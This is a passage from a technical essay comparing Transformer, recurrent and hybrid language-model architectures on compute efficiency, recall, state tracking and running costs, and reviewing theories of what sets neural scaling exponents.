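Qiao and colleagues found even less difference between designs. They compared a full-attention Transformer with six hybrids, three with recurrent layers (Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and the simpler Lightning Attention) and three with sliding windows of different sizes. Each hybrid had as many full-attention layers as recurrent or sliding-window layers. They trained models of 15 to 104 million parameters on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, then used formulas fitted to the results to predict the loss at 480 million parameters. All seven curves closely overlapped.

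This doesn't refute the Olmo result. For a model of that size trained on 48 billion tokens, the fixed-exponent fit for Olmo puts the hybrid ahead by only about 0.04. That gap is easy to miss on a chart but is equivalent to a good deal of compute. The ratio of layers also differed, and a better data coefficient can help a model less the longer it trains.

Qiao and colleagues offer a reason for hybrids to resemble one another. They took trained hybrids and limited the less compute-intensive layers to about the last 2,000 tokens. Performance on long texts barely changed, but it got much worse when they limited the full-attention layers in the same way. Even Gated DeltaNet, whose memory could in principle reach back to the start of the text, carried little information from far away. If full-attention layers carry the distant information in every hybrid, we would expect the hybrids to perform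 about equally well.

### What current open-weight models use

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so outsiders can see which architecture they chose. By late 2026 many had moved away from full attention in every layer, but in different directions:

| Model | Developer | How its layers read earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Kimi Delta Attention (recurrent) and full attention, about 3:1 |
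| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | Gated DeltaNet and attention |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | Mamba-2 in 85% of attention and recurrent layers, attention in 15% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | Sliding-window and full attention |
| Recent DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | Sparse attention |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | Sparse attention |

Kimi K3, from July 2026, is the largest hybrid here. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion run on each token, and uses full attention in every fourth layer and the last one, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Its recurrent layers extend Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what to forget. Moonshot released the weights of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly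 in its later training.

Sparse attention is a different way to save compute. The model keeps the keys and values for the whole text, but each query attends to only some of them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in MiniMax-M3. A small network scores blocks of 128 tokens and picks the 16 most relevant, and ordinary attention then runs on those 2,048 tokens. Such a model has no recurrence and is still a Transformer.

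There is no agreed successor to full attention. The designs in the table range from mostly recurrent to purely attention-based, and models of both kinds compete near the top of the open-weight field. We would expect roughly this if the choice of design makes a moderate difference to quality.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax has tried three designs in under two years. MiniMax-Text-01 mixed Lightning Attention with full attention. M2, released in October 2025, went back to full attention in all 62 layers, and M3 uses sparse attention.

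*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains why MiniMax returned to full attention. Small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires chaining several facts together to reach an answer. MiniMax then built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But the team didn't know whether the test would still predict real performance at a larger scale, or what other weaknesses they had missed.

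The second reason was practical. Software for full attention is mature, while many recurrent layers leave chips idle while data arrives from memory, even in training. Recurrent layers are also more sensitive to rounding errors. Ai2 ran into this problem with Olmo Hybrid, whose scores dropped sharply until engineers turned off a standard software optimization. Turning it off made the model generate text more slowly.

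MiniMax also tested sliding-window hybrids for M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that these matched full attention on MMLU (85.6 against 85.5) and on math problems (60.3 for both). On a word-counting test with texts of 128,000 tokens, however, the hybrids scored 72 and full attention scored 90. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes sliding-window hybrids that do match or beat full attention, with an added learned setting that lets an attention head ignore the text when nothing in it is useful.

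This may be because MiniMax converted a model it had already partly trained with full attention. Sun suspects that the attention heads responsible for long-range lookups form early and can hardly adjust later. If so, the failure is evidence that converting a model is difficult, and weaker evidence about hybrids trained from the start.

MiniMax's experience is some evidence against premise 2, since a hybrid with equal benchmark scores still had a serious defect. It's weaker evidence about training efficiency, because Sun describes a defect in reasoning and not a need for more compute to reach the same loss.

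### Cheaper to run, or better at learning?

A company can adopt a hybrid because it costs less to run on long texts or because it learns more from the same training compute. Only the second advantage raises the compute multiplier above 1, so a forecaster shouldn't count every new hybrid as evidence of algorithmic progress in training.

Most explanations of why developers build hybrids mention efficiency. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes hybrids as a way to make inference (running the trained model) more efficient without losing the ability to retrieve details from long texts. Sun calls the whole search for efficient attention "a race to save compute". In Sun's view, a developer who wanted the same quality from fewer tokens would pursue other methods.

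The Olmo results contradict Sun on that last point, and so does Moonshot's 2025 report *Kimi Linear*. It presents its hybrid as the first to outperform full attention in fair comparisons, on short texts as well as long ones. Any advantage on short texts is hard to attribute to using less compute for attention.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation. Its experiments suggest that recurrent layers are good at storing knowledge and using the last few words, while attention is needed to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. These results fit Olmo Hybrid's large gain on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge. They also conflict with the usual argument for recurrent layers, that they handle very long texts.

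It is still unclear how much better hybrids learn at the largest scale. Moonshot said that training Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. But *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* attributes this figure to the combination of new recurrent layers, new connections between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training recipes. The hybrid design alone must account for less than the full 2.5-fold gain, unless some of the other changes did harm. For now, the best estimate from the Olmo experiments is a multiplier of about 1.5 to 1.7 over the Transformer, which is within the factor of 2 that separated the successful recurrent designs.

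The two reasons for adoption also overlap. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many long answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Most of the work in this stage is generating text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that generating answers of 32,000 tokens for one such training run would take 73,800 GPU-hours with Olmo 3. Olmo Hybrid would take 44,200, or 58,900 with the slower software setting that keeps it accurate. Olmo 3 7B stores unusually large keys and values, so other Transformers would probably need fewer GPU-hours than it does. Still, a design that takes less GPU time to run can also reduce the GPU time needed for this stage of training, and a multiplier calculated from pretraining loss leaves out that reduction.

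## What equal loss does not show

Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, so an ability that matters for only a few tokens barely affects it. This is a reason to doubt Premise 2, the claim that two models with the same loss can do roughly the same things.

Suppose that for one token in 1,000, a model has to look up a detail from far back in the text. One model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. Their losses on that token differ by ln(0.9/0.01) ≈ 4.5, which changes the average loss by only 0.0045. At Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97, the model that is bad at lookups could make up the difference by predicting the rest of the text as well as if it had been trained with about 1.2 times the compute. The two models would then have equal loss, although one gets most lookups right and the other almost none.

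*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformers of similar sizes. Mamba had lower perplexity on ordinary text, but Pythia was far better at copying passages from its prompt and at finding a number in a phone book included in the prompt.

### Copying and recall

A simple counting argument shows why a fixed memory limits copying. A recurrent model with b bits of memory has at most 2^b possible memory states. Once it has read a text, what it writes depends on that text only through the state, so it can produce at most 2^b different outputs. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible texts of length L. If they are all equally likely, the model copies the text correctly with a probability of at most 2^b/V^L. To succeed at least half the time, it needs

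b ≥ L log₂V − 1

bits of memory. A Transformer avoids this limit because it stores keys and values for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues proved that even a two-layer Transformer can copy very long random texts. It finds the earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and writes the token that came next there.

The counting limit is very loose. A recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 numbers of 16 bits each, and specifying one token from its vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so by counting alone a single layer could hold a text of about 500,000 tokens. Recurrent models fail much sooner in practice, because stored entries interfere and because training doesn't find such an efficient code. In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, the best recurrent model needed about 100 times as many examples as a Transformer to learn to copy strings of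 up to 300 letters. Recurrent models that had learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as the strings got longer.

Newer recurrent designs do better. Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Tasklets*, trained 24 architectures on 16 small tasks. Attention was best at recall, and some designs that can overwrite the value stored under a key, such as Gated DeltaNet, came close behind. Most designs in Mamba's family, which can only fade old memories and add new ones, struggled. These models had at most 200,000 parameters, and the researchers deliberately made their memories small for the task. The small size matters a lot, because *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) found that modern recurrent layers differed in recall at a width of 32, but every design solved every setting at a width of 128.

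Large models still have this problem on long texts. Merrill and colleagues tested Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model with 7 billion parameters and about the same training compute as Olmo 3. On multiple-choice science questions, it scored 64.2 against 66.2 for Olmo 3. On the RULER recall test, it scored 68.2 against 94.9 at 4,000 tokens and 4.7 against 78.3 at 32,000. The two models had different training data, and developers don't all adapt their models to equally long texts, so the gap at 32,000 tokens probably isn't all due to architecture. But the gap is already large at 4,000 tokens, which is not a long text.

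Researchers have responded by measuring recall separately. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) does so, citing earlier work that traced much of the quality gap between efficient designs and Transformers to recall.

### State tracking

In a shell game with five cups, someone swaps two cups at a time, and after many swaps you have to say where the ball is. This requires state tracking, as does following a chess game or the variables in a program. A recurrent model can keep the current arrangement in memory and update it at each swap. A Transformer processes all the swaps at once in a fixed number of layers, so it has to compress a long chain of updates into a few parallel steps.

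Merrill and colleagues explain the difficulty with circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the depth of the circuits that can solve them. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by certain constant-depth circuits. Tracking swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, which allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes differ, which is a standard conjecture, no fixed-depth Transformer can track these swaps in sequences of every length.

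This theorem leaves open what happens at ordinary lengths. A Transformer could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take about seven rounds for 128 swaps. A model with dozens of layers is deep enough to do this. Experiments are needed to determine whether training finds such a solution.

Recurrence alone isn't enough for state tracking either. In tests by Zuhri and colleagues, attention and the modern recurrent designs with linear updates all scored near zero on it. The older LSTM and GRU did much better, although they were poor at recall. So recurrent designs lost the ability to track state when researchers simplified the updates to make them train quickly. The scoring was strict, since one mistake in 128 running answers counted as a failure.

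Olmo Hybrid recovers state tracking by doubling the erasing term in its memory update. For example, with the key k = (1, −1)/√2, β = 1 and no fading, the ordinary update multiplies the memory by I − kkᵀ, which replaces two stored values with their average and so erases the difference between them. The doubled version multiplies it by I − 2kkᵀ, which swaps them. The swap matrix has an eigenvalue of −1, meaning it reverses one direction, while the ordinary update has no negative eigenvalues. Zuhri and colleagues describe Gated DeltaNet without the doubling, which may be why it failed their state-tracking tasks.

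### Tasks that need both

In the task that Merrill and colleagues call state-based recall, a short program stores a list of bits, sets five variables to positions in the list, swaps the variables many times and then reads the bit at the position one of them holds. They proved that a hybrid can solve this task either by using recurrent layers to track the swaps and then attention to look up the bit, or by using attention to look up all five bits and then recurrent layers to track the swaps. A purely recurrent model can't handle lists of arbitrary length, by essentially the counting argument above. A Transformer can't handle an arbitrary number of swaps if the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ is true.

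They also trained four-layer models on programs like these. The table gives accuracy at the hardest level, with 128 updates, 128 bits or both.

| Model | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid, negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
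| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the theory can't be the whole explanation. The Transformer scored only 0.51 on state tracking with four updates. No theorem rules out success at that length, so the model failed to learn something it could have represented. The scores also come from the best of many training runs, and the training programs for tasks with swaps revealed some intermediate values.

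The same change to the eigenvalues made almost no difference on text. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid needed 0.669 bits per byte of benchmark text with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without. This is the most direct evidence here against premise 2, because the two designs are almost equally good at predicting text but differ greatly in what they can learn to do.

The models in the table were trained directly on the tasks, though, and Merrill and colleagues don't report whether the two text models differed at state tracking. Perhaps ordinary text contains so little state tracking that neither model learned it well. The researchers acknowledge that the result may also conflict with their view that hybrids learn better from text because they can express more tasks. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear leave out negative eigenvalues.

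*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, March 2026) proves a related theorem about the resources a model needs. In one task, the model must find the most recent number in a text and then output the token that many places back. A purely recurrent model must store every token the number might point to. In a Transformer whose layers each cover a limited window, the windows must add up to at least as far back as the number might be. A hybrid needs much less, because a recurrent layer can carry the number forward and an attention layer with a short window can pick out the token.

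The task is still possible for a pure design. A Transformer with full attention meets the condition, but it has to keep the whole text in memory. In experiments on this task and a recall task, trained hybrids roughly matched or outperformed pure models with six times as many parameters.

### Problems longer than the training examples

A model can solve every problem of the lengths it trained on and still fail on longer ones. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* with a puzzle in which five people swap colored balls. They trained models on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, then tested whether the models could give the final position of all five balls after longer sequences.

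"Recurrent" has a different meaning in this study. The recurrent model is a looped Transformer, which runs the same block of layers once for each swap in the problem. It has full attention and no fixed-size memory.

| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer, 7 layers, width 128 | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary Transformer, 12 layers, width 256 | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Looped Transformer, 1-layer block, width 128 | 90.6% | 4.6% |
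| Looped Transformer, 4-layer block, width 256 | 99.4% | 35.1% |

Making the ordinary Transformer deeper and wider helped a little just beyond the training range and not at all on 20 to 40 swaps. But the larger looped model also used far more compute per problem, running 120 layers on 30 swaps against 12 for the larger ordinary model. The fairest comparison is between the two smaller models, which used about the same compute on problems of the training lengths. The gap between them at 20 to 40 swaps was small, 4.6% against 0.0%.

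The gain also depended on the input format. The successful models received each swap as a single token and had no information about absolute position. When Jung and colleagues wrote the swaps as sentences, the small looped model either failed to learn the task or scored 0.3% on 11 to 19 swaps. No model managed 40 to 80 swaps, even with extra loops. The study shows that architecture can extend the range of problem lengths a model handles, but the effect hasn't yet carried over to anything close to ordinary language.

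### Costs that training loss leaves out

Two models with equal loss can need very different amounts of memory to run. On a text of about 32,000 tokens, the sliding-window layers that Olmo Hybrid replaced need about 15 times as much memory as its recurrent layers. The ratio is 485 for full-attention layers, but few developers would save that much, because many Transformers let several queries share the same keys and values, which reduces the ratio to 121.

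The saving for the whole model is even smaller, because a quarter of the layers keep full attention and use nearly all the memory. We can calculate from Merrill and colleagues' figures that a 3:1 hybrid saves about three quarters of the memory used by a Transformer with full attention in every layer, but only about a quarter of the memory used by Olmo 3, which mixes sliding-window and full attention.

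Speed depends mostly on the length of the text. Mitra, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context*, timed existing models on a consumer graphics card. Below 8,000 tokens, Transformers were up to 1.9 times as fast as recurrent models. With a 57,000-token prompt, a 1.5-billion-parameter Transformer (Qwen2.5) took 8.2 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 3.0 seconds for a hybrid of the same size (Falcon-H1) and 1.4 seconds for a slightly smaller Mamba-2. The hybrid was about as accurate as the Transformer on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods (49% against 47%), while Mamba-2 scored 36%. These models had different training data, so their accuracies are weak evidence about architecture. The timings also come from basic software that lacks the memory management large services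 use.

Lower running costs can make a model more capable. For the same money, a developer can let it write longer chains of reasoning, have it try a problem several times, or generate more practice answers for reinforcement learning. For answers of 8,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues estimate that a training run would take 9,100 GPU-hours with Olmo 3 and 3,700 with Olmo Hybrid in its slower, accurate setting. The same hardware budget would produce about 2.5 times as many practice answers with Olmo Hybrid.

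Most of that saving comes from using less memory, since writing 1,024 answers at once takes 56 GPUs with Olmo 3 and 24 with the hybrid. At 32,000 tokens the advantage falls to about 1.25 times. How much capability the extra practice would add is unknown, because Ai2 had not yet run this stage of training on the hybrid.

### Can reasoning, tools and a little attention close the gaps?

Most of the failures above occur when a model has to answer immediately. If it can write out intermediate steps, the text holds the current state and the model can use it as input. Each new token also adds another pass through all the layers, so the model's depth no longer fixes the number of steps.

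In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026) used five synthetic tasks to compare versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid that answer directly with versions that reason first. Whether a model reasoned first made far more difference than its architecture.

One of the tasks was state-based recall, at which the small hybrid had been perfect. When answering directly, the full-size hybrid scored 0.32 to 0.43, below the Transformer's 0.43 to 0.53. With reasoning, both models were nearly perfect on the easiest problems and declined together toward chance on the hardest. The hybrid advantage that theory predicts appeared in four-layer models trained on the task but not in full-size language models.

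Even with reasoning, each model still did better on some tasks. The hybrid scored 0.94 to the Transformer's 0.49 on a task that required tracking 32 collisions among 32 particles, while the Transformer scored 0.56 to the hybrid's 0.30 on arithmetic that required looking up many earlier variables. The exact sizes of these gaps are not very informative, because they come from a single pair of models and the Transformer appears to have gone through more stages of reasoning training. In many of the failures, the model also repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

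Tools help in a similar way. A model that can run code can track any number of swaps with a few lines of Python, and one that can search a document doesn't need to remember every phone number in it. A few attention layers can also greatly improve recall. Olmo Hybrid scored 86.4 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, while the purely recurrent Falcon Mamba scored 4.7. But a few attention layers are not always enough. MiniMax found that its hybrid was bad at multi-hop reasoning.

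So the reply is mostly right about models that have some attention and room to reason. For them, premise 2 is a fair approximation across broad sets of tasks, though not for each task separately. The premise fails for purely recurrent models on long texts. Reasoning also takes extra compute, so an apparent difference in ability becomes a difference in the compute needed per answer. Tracking 128 swaps in writing takes hundreds of tokens, each requiring a full pass through the model, while a suitable recurrent layer can track them as it processes the text.

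## Why the scaling exponent might not depend on design

The matched comparisons cover only compute budgets small enough for researchers to run many times. The near-tie will last at larger scales only if the designs share a scaling exponent, and the measured exponents are too noisy to show whether they do. The case for a shared exponent therefore rests partly on theory. If we knew what sets the exponent, we could tell whether a new architecture would change it.

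In many theories, the exponent comes from the structure of the training data, which doesn't change with the architecture. A newer theory attributes the exponent to components that nearly all language models share.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

To continue "2534 + 7261 =", a model has to add, and to continue a conversation between physicists it has to know some physics. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, treat a language model as a collection of such skills. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and training adds the most common skills first. The scaling law then follows in a few steps:

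1. Rank the skills from most to least common. Assume that each token depends on exactly one skill, and that the share of tokens depending on skill k is p_k = k^(−(1+a))/Z. The number a describes the text, and Z makes the shares add up to 1. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern.
2. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss by Δ on every token that depends on it. A model with the first n skills lacks all the later ones, so its reducible loss is Δ(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …). Replacing the sum with an integral gives (Δ/Z) ∫ k^(−(1+a)) dk from n to infinity, which is (Δ/aZ) × n^(−a).
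3. If each skill takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for n = N/c skills. Its reducible loss is proportional to c^a × N^(−a).
4. If a model needs T examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens is the one for which D × p_n = T. That gives n = (D/ZT)^(1/(1+a)), so reducible loss is proportional to (D/T)^(−a/(1+a)).
5. Learning n skills therefore takes N = cn parameters and D = ZTn^(1+a) tokens. The compute is 6ND = 6ZcT × n^(2+a), and reducible loss falls as C^(−a/(2+a)).

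Michaud and colleagues stop at the fourth step, but the fifth follows directly from it.

The architecture affects only c and T, because a is a property of the text. The compute needed to learn a given set of skills is proportional to cT, so the compute multiplier between two designs is the ratio of their cT values. A design that needs 20% fewer parameters and 20% fewer examples per skill has a multiplier of 1/(0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.6 at every scale.

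This result depends on every skill taking up the same number of parameters. If skill k instead takes up a number proportional to k^s, learning n skills takes about n^(1+s) parameters, and reducible loss falls as N^(−a/(1+s)). A design that reduced the parameters needed for rare skills relative to common ones would lower s and raise the exponent. The skills account therefore implies that the exponent stays fixed when a design reduces the parameters needed for every skill by the same factor, but it gives no reason to expect every design to do so.

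### How well the skills account fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 tasks. In each task, a small network had to work out whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an even or odd number. They set the task frequencies to follow a power law with a = 0.4. The networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rates. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built its main assumptions into the data.

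They then looked at Pythia models trained on ordinary text. The loss of the six smaller models fell as N^(−0.083), which would mean skill frequencies fall as k^(−1.08). To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions, counting each group as one skill. The group sizes fell as about k^(−1.24), with an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the exponent.

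That agreement is weak evidence. The figure of 0.083 describes total loss, while the derivation concerns reducible loss. With the α of 0.348 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, skill frequencies should fall as k^(−1.35), and the groups are consistent with that too. Predictions of most individual tokens also improved gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that each of these tokens depends on several skills, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

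A stricter test compares the two exponents. If α = a and β = a/(1+a), then β must be smaller than α. An α of 0.348 would imply a β of 0.26, but the corrected Chinchilla fit has a β of 0.366.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds a similar problem with training steps, for which the original account usually gives too small an exponent. It proposes a variant, the Domino model, which learns skills at a steady pace when trained with an adaptive optimizer (a rule for updating parameters that adjusts the size of each update). The exponents for model size and training steps are then equal, which is closer to the measurements. So even in a theory built on skills, the exponent depends partly on the optimizer.

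Other data-based theories don't assume separate skills. In one, a network approximates a smooth function on a low-dimensional surface, and the exponent depends on the surface's dimension. The post *neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* derives both this account and the skills account from a single model of how data clusters. The derivation uses an idealized general-purpose learner whose best performance depends only on the data, so architecture is irrelevant by assumption.

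### Why a more expressive design might need less data

Merrill and colleagues extended the skills account to explain why Olmo Hybrid learned more from each token than a Transformer. They assume that an architecture can't express some fraction ε of tasks, and that this fraction is the same for common and rare tasks. A model can still approximate one of these tasks with a large lookup table, but this takes more parameters (c′ instead of c) and more examples (T′ instead of T).

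The average cost of a task is then (1−ε)c + εc′ parameters. Putting this in place of c in step 3 changes the coefficient A and leaves the exponent alone. The same happens with data. If the model eventually learns both kinds of task equally well, the data coefficient B is proportional to

(1−ε)T^β + ε(T′)^β

where β is still a/(1+a). Merrill and colleagues think the version that best fits their results is one in which inexpressible tasks need more examples but no extra parameters.

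The Transformer's B was about 13% higher than the hybrid's in the fit with both exponents at 0.22. To explain that gap, the Transformer would have to be unable to express about 8% of tasks, assuming that the hybrid could express every task and that inexpressible tasks needed 100 times as many examples. That seems high if those tasks are mostly state tracking, since removing negative eigenvalues hardly changed the hybrid's performance on text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that, even without negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet may express some tasks that a Transformer can't. They also mention more stable training as a possible cause of the gains.

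Two changes to the assumptions would matter a lot to a forecaster, because either would make a more expressive design's advantage grow with scale. First, if a model could never fully learn inexpressible tasks, the less expressive design would have a higher irreducible loss. The compute multiplier would then grow without limit as the more expressive design approached that loss, even if the exponents were identical. The Olmo experiments found no clear evidence of a difference in irreducible loss. Second, if inexpressible tasks were mostly rare, the more expressive design would gain more, at least for a while, as models grew large enough to learn rare tasks.

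### Exponents that come from shared components

Liu and Gore argue that the details of the data affect only the coefficients. They divide reducible loss into three parts:

- The first comes from unfinished training. A language model's last operation, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident about the right tokens, the gradients shrink and learning slows. This part of the loss falls as τ^(−1/3), where τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, so halving it takes eight times as much training.
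- The second comes from limited width. A model represents far more features than the length m of its internal vectors allows it to keep apart, so the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and this part of the loss also falls as 1/m.
- The third comes from limited depth. Most layers make similar small corrections to the same running result, so their errors partly average out. With ℓ layers, this part falls as 1/ℓ.

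A Transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. The best ratio of width to depth stays constant as the model grows, so N is proportional to m³, and both 1/m and 1/ℓ fall as N^(−1/3). If the model sees each token only once, D is roughly proportional to τ, and the first part falls as D^(−1/3). With α and β both equal to 1/3, the compute exponent is αβ/(α+β) = 1/6.

Liu and Gore fitted this formula to eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the time exponent vary for four of the models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37. Pythia's limited range of sizes makes it a weaker test of width and depth. The reconstructed Chinchilla data and a third family of Transformers, Farseer, also agree with the theory. However, Liu and Gore left out Chinchilla models with very little training because those models don't follow the formula. The exponents in the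 Olmo study were lower, but very uncertain.

All these models are Transformers, so the fits can't show that recurrent models have the same exponents. But xLSTM, Mamba-3 and Olmo Hybrid also stack many layers and end in a softmax, so they plausibly have the same exponents. Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts and looped Transformers to keep the same exponents, as long as the three mechanisms still operate.

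The two accounts disagree most about data. In the skills account, training on text with a different mix of common and rare skills would change the exponent. Liu and Gore think such a change in the data would usually affect only the coefficients. They also think pretraining is limited more by the number of training steps than by the supply of new text, so developers with a large and varied dataset could keep lowering the loss by reusing it.

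### Power laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data does not. They connected about 8,000 points at random, so that every point had a similar number of links, and generated sequences by walking along the links. They then trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next point in these sequences, which contain no power laws.

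The loss still followed a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, and power laws fitted far better than exponential curves. A smooth power law in loss is therefore weaker evidence for the skills account than it first appears, because models can produce one without any ranking of skills by frequency.

The result doesn't fully support Liu and Gore either, since these exponents are far from 1/3. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained Transformers on text written by simpler and simpler language models, down to one that considers only the previous token. The data exponent stayed near 0.5, but the exponent for model size changed steadily with the complexity of the text, so the kind of data seems to affect at least one exponent. Liu and Gore could reply that their softmax mechanism needs sharply peaked predictions, which the random walks don't provide because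 each step leads to one of about 13 equally likely neighbors.

### Theories in which the exponent can change

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the optimizer can change the exponent in a very simple network. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. They trained networks of 25 to 5,000 features with five optimizers on six kinds of data. The table gives the exponents for data whose variation falls off about as it does in natural language.

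| Optimizer | Exponent for model size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.12 | ±0.07 |
| Stand-in for AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models | 0.16 | ±0.07 |
| Stand-in for Muon, a newer optimizer | 0.31 | ±0.03 |
| Full natural gradient | 0.31 | ±0.02 |

Plain gradient descent learns the directions in which the data varies most and neglects the others. The stronger optimizers learn all directions at similar speeds, so a larger network can use more of its capacity. But plain gradient descent stopped after 2,000 steps, while the natural gradient method solved the problem exactly, so some of the gap may come from unfinished training. The networks also lack attention, softmax and learned internal features.

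The results for real language models are mixed. Ramani and Jain cite work by Zixi Chen and colleagues, who found that Muon and similar optimizers kept an advantage of about 1.4 times over AdamW between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues saw the advantage shrink from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times by 1.2 billion parameters. A better exponent should make the advantage grow with scale, but neither study found that it did.

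*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) offers a more general theory of when two systems (architectures together with their training methods) share an exponent. In the skills account, every system learns skills in order of frequency. Wang's theory allows a system to skip a valuable skill and learn less valuable ones first.

Suppose a system has learned N skills, including the J most valuable but not skill J+1, and J grows as N^ρ, where ρ is at most 1. If the other skills it has learned are worth little, its reducible loss is proportional to J^(−a), or N^(−ρa). At best, it lacks only skill J+1 and the skills ranked beyond about N. Skill J+1 adds a loss of about J^(−(1+a)), or N^(−ρ(1+a)), and the rest add about N^(−a). The exponent therefore lies between ρa and the smaller of a and ρ(1+a).

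With a = 0.6 and ρ = 0.25, that range runs from 0.15 to 0.40, so two systems trained on the same text could have very different exponents. If ρ = 1 for both systems, both exponents equal a. Designs therefore share an exponent when they learn skills in nearly the order of their value, which is already an assumption of the skills account.

Wang hasn't tested the theory on trained networks, but points to several cases in which design did change the exponent. One is building the symmetries of the problem into networks that predict the forces between atoms. Another is an artificial language whose nested structure suited convolutional networks, which scaled faster on it than Transformers. Both designs built in something true about the task. It is less clear what a designer could build in for ordinary text, which covers almost every subject.

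Wang also cites evidence that the exponent may not depend on design. Volkova and colleagues compared optimizers and got more stable extrapolations by giving them all the same exponents. Bansal and colleagues found that data exponents stayed stable under several changes to the training setup.

### What the theories predict for a new design

The theories make different predictions about which new designs would have a better exponent:

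| Theory | Effect of a design that only lowers costs evenly | What could improve the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Skills account (Michaud and colleagues) | Constant multiplier | Making rare skills cheaper relative to common ones |
| Expressivity (Merrill and colleagues) | Constant multiplier | Nothing, if inexpressible tasks are equally common at every rank |
| Shared components (Liu and Gore) | Constant multiplier | Changing how the softmax, width or depth limits the loss |
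| Optimizer dependence (Ramani and Jain) | Not covered | An optimizer that learns neglected directions faster |
| Coupled scaling (Wang) | Constant multiplier, if the learning order stays the same | Learning valuable skills with fewer gaps |

None of these mechanisms guarantees a fixed exponent. But changing one may help less than it seems, because the others still limit the model. Liu and Gore mention that the depth part of the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³ instead of 1/ℓ if layers worked together as successive steps of one smooth process. The best shape would then keep m proportional to ℓ³, so N would grow as ℓ⁷ and the loss from limited size would fall as N^(−3/7). By the same formula as before, the compute exponent would rise only from 1/6 to 3/16, or by about 13%. If the two designs started out tied, the new one would have a multiplier of about 2.4 after a thousandfold increase in compute.

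Faster learning would help more. If the time exponent rose from 1/3 to 1/2, the compute exponent would be 1/5, and the multiplier after the same thousandfold increase would be about 4. In Liu and Gore's theory, when developers split compute optimally, half of the reducible loss comes from unfinished training, a third from limited width, and a sixth from limited depth. The time exponent comes from the softmax and the way gradients shrink during training, so the most valuable change might be to the training objective or the optimizer rather than the architecture.

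## Designs whose advantage grows with compute

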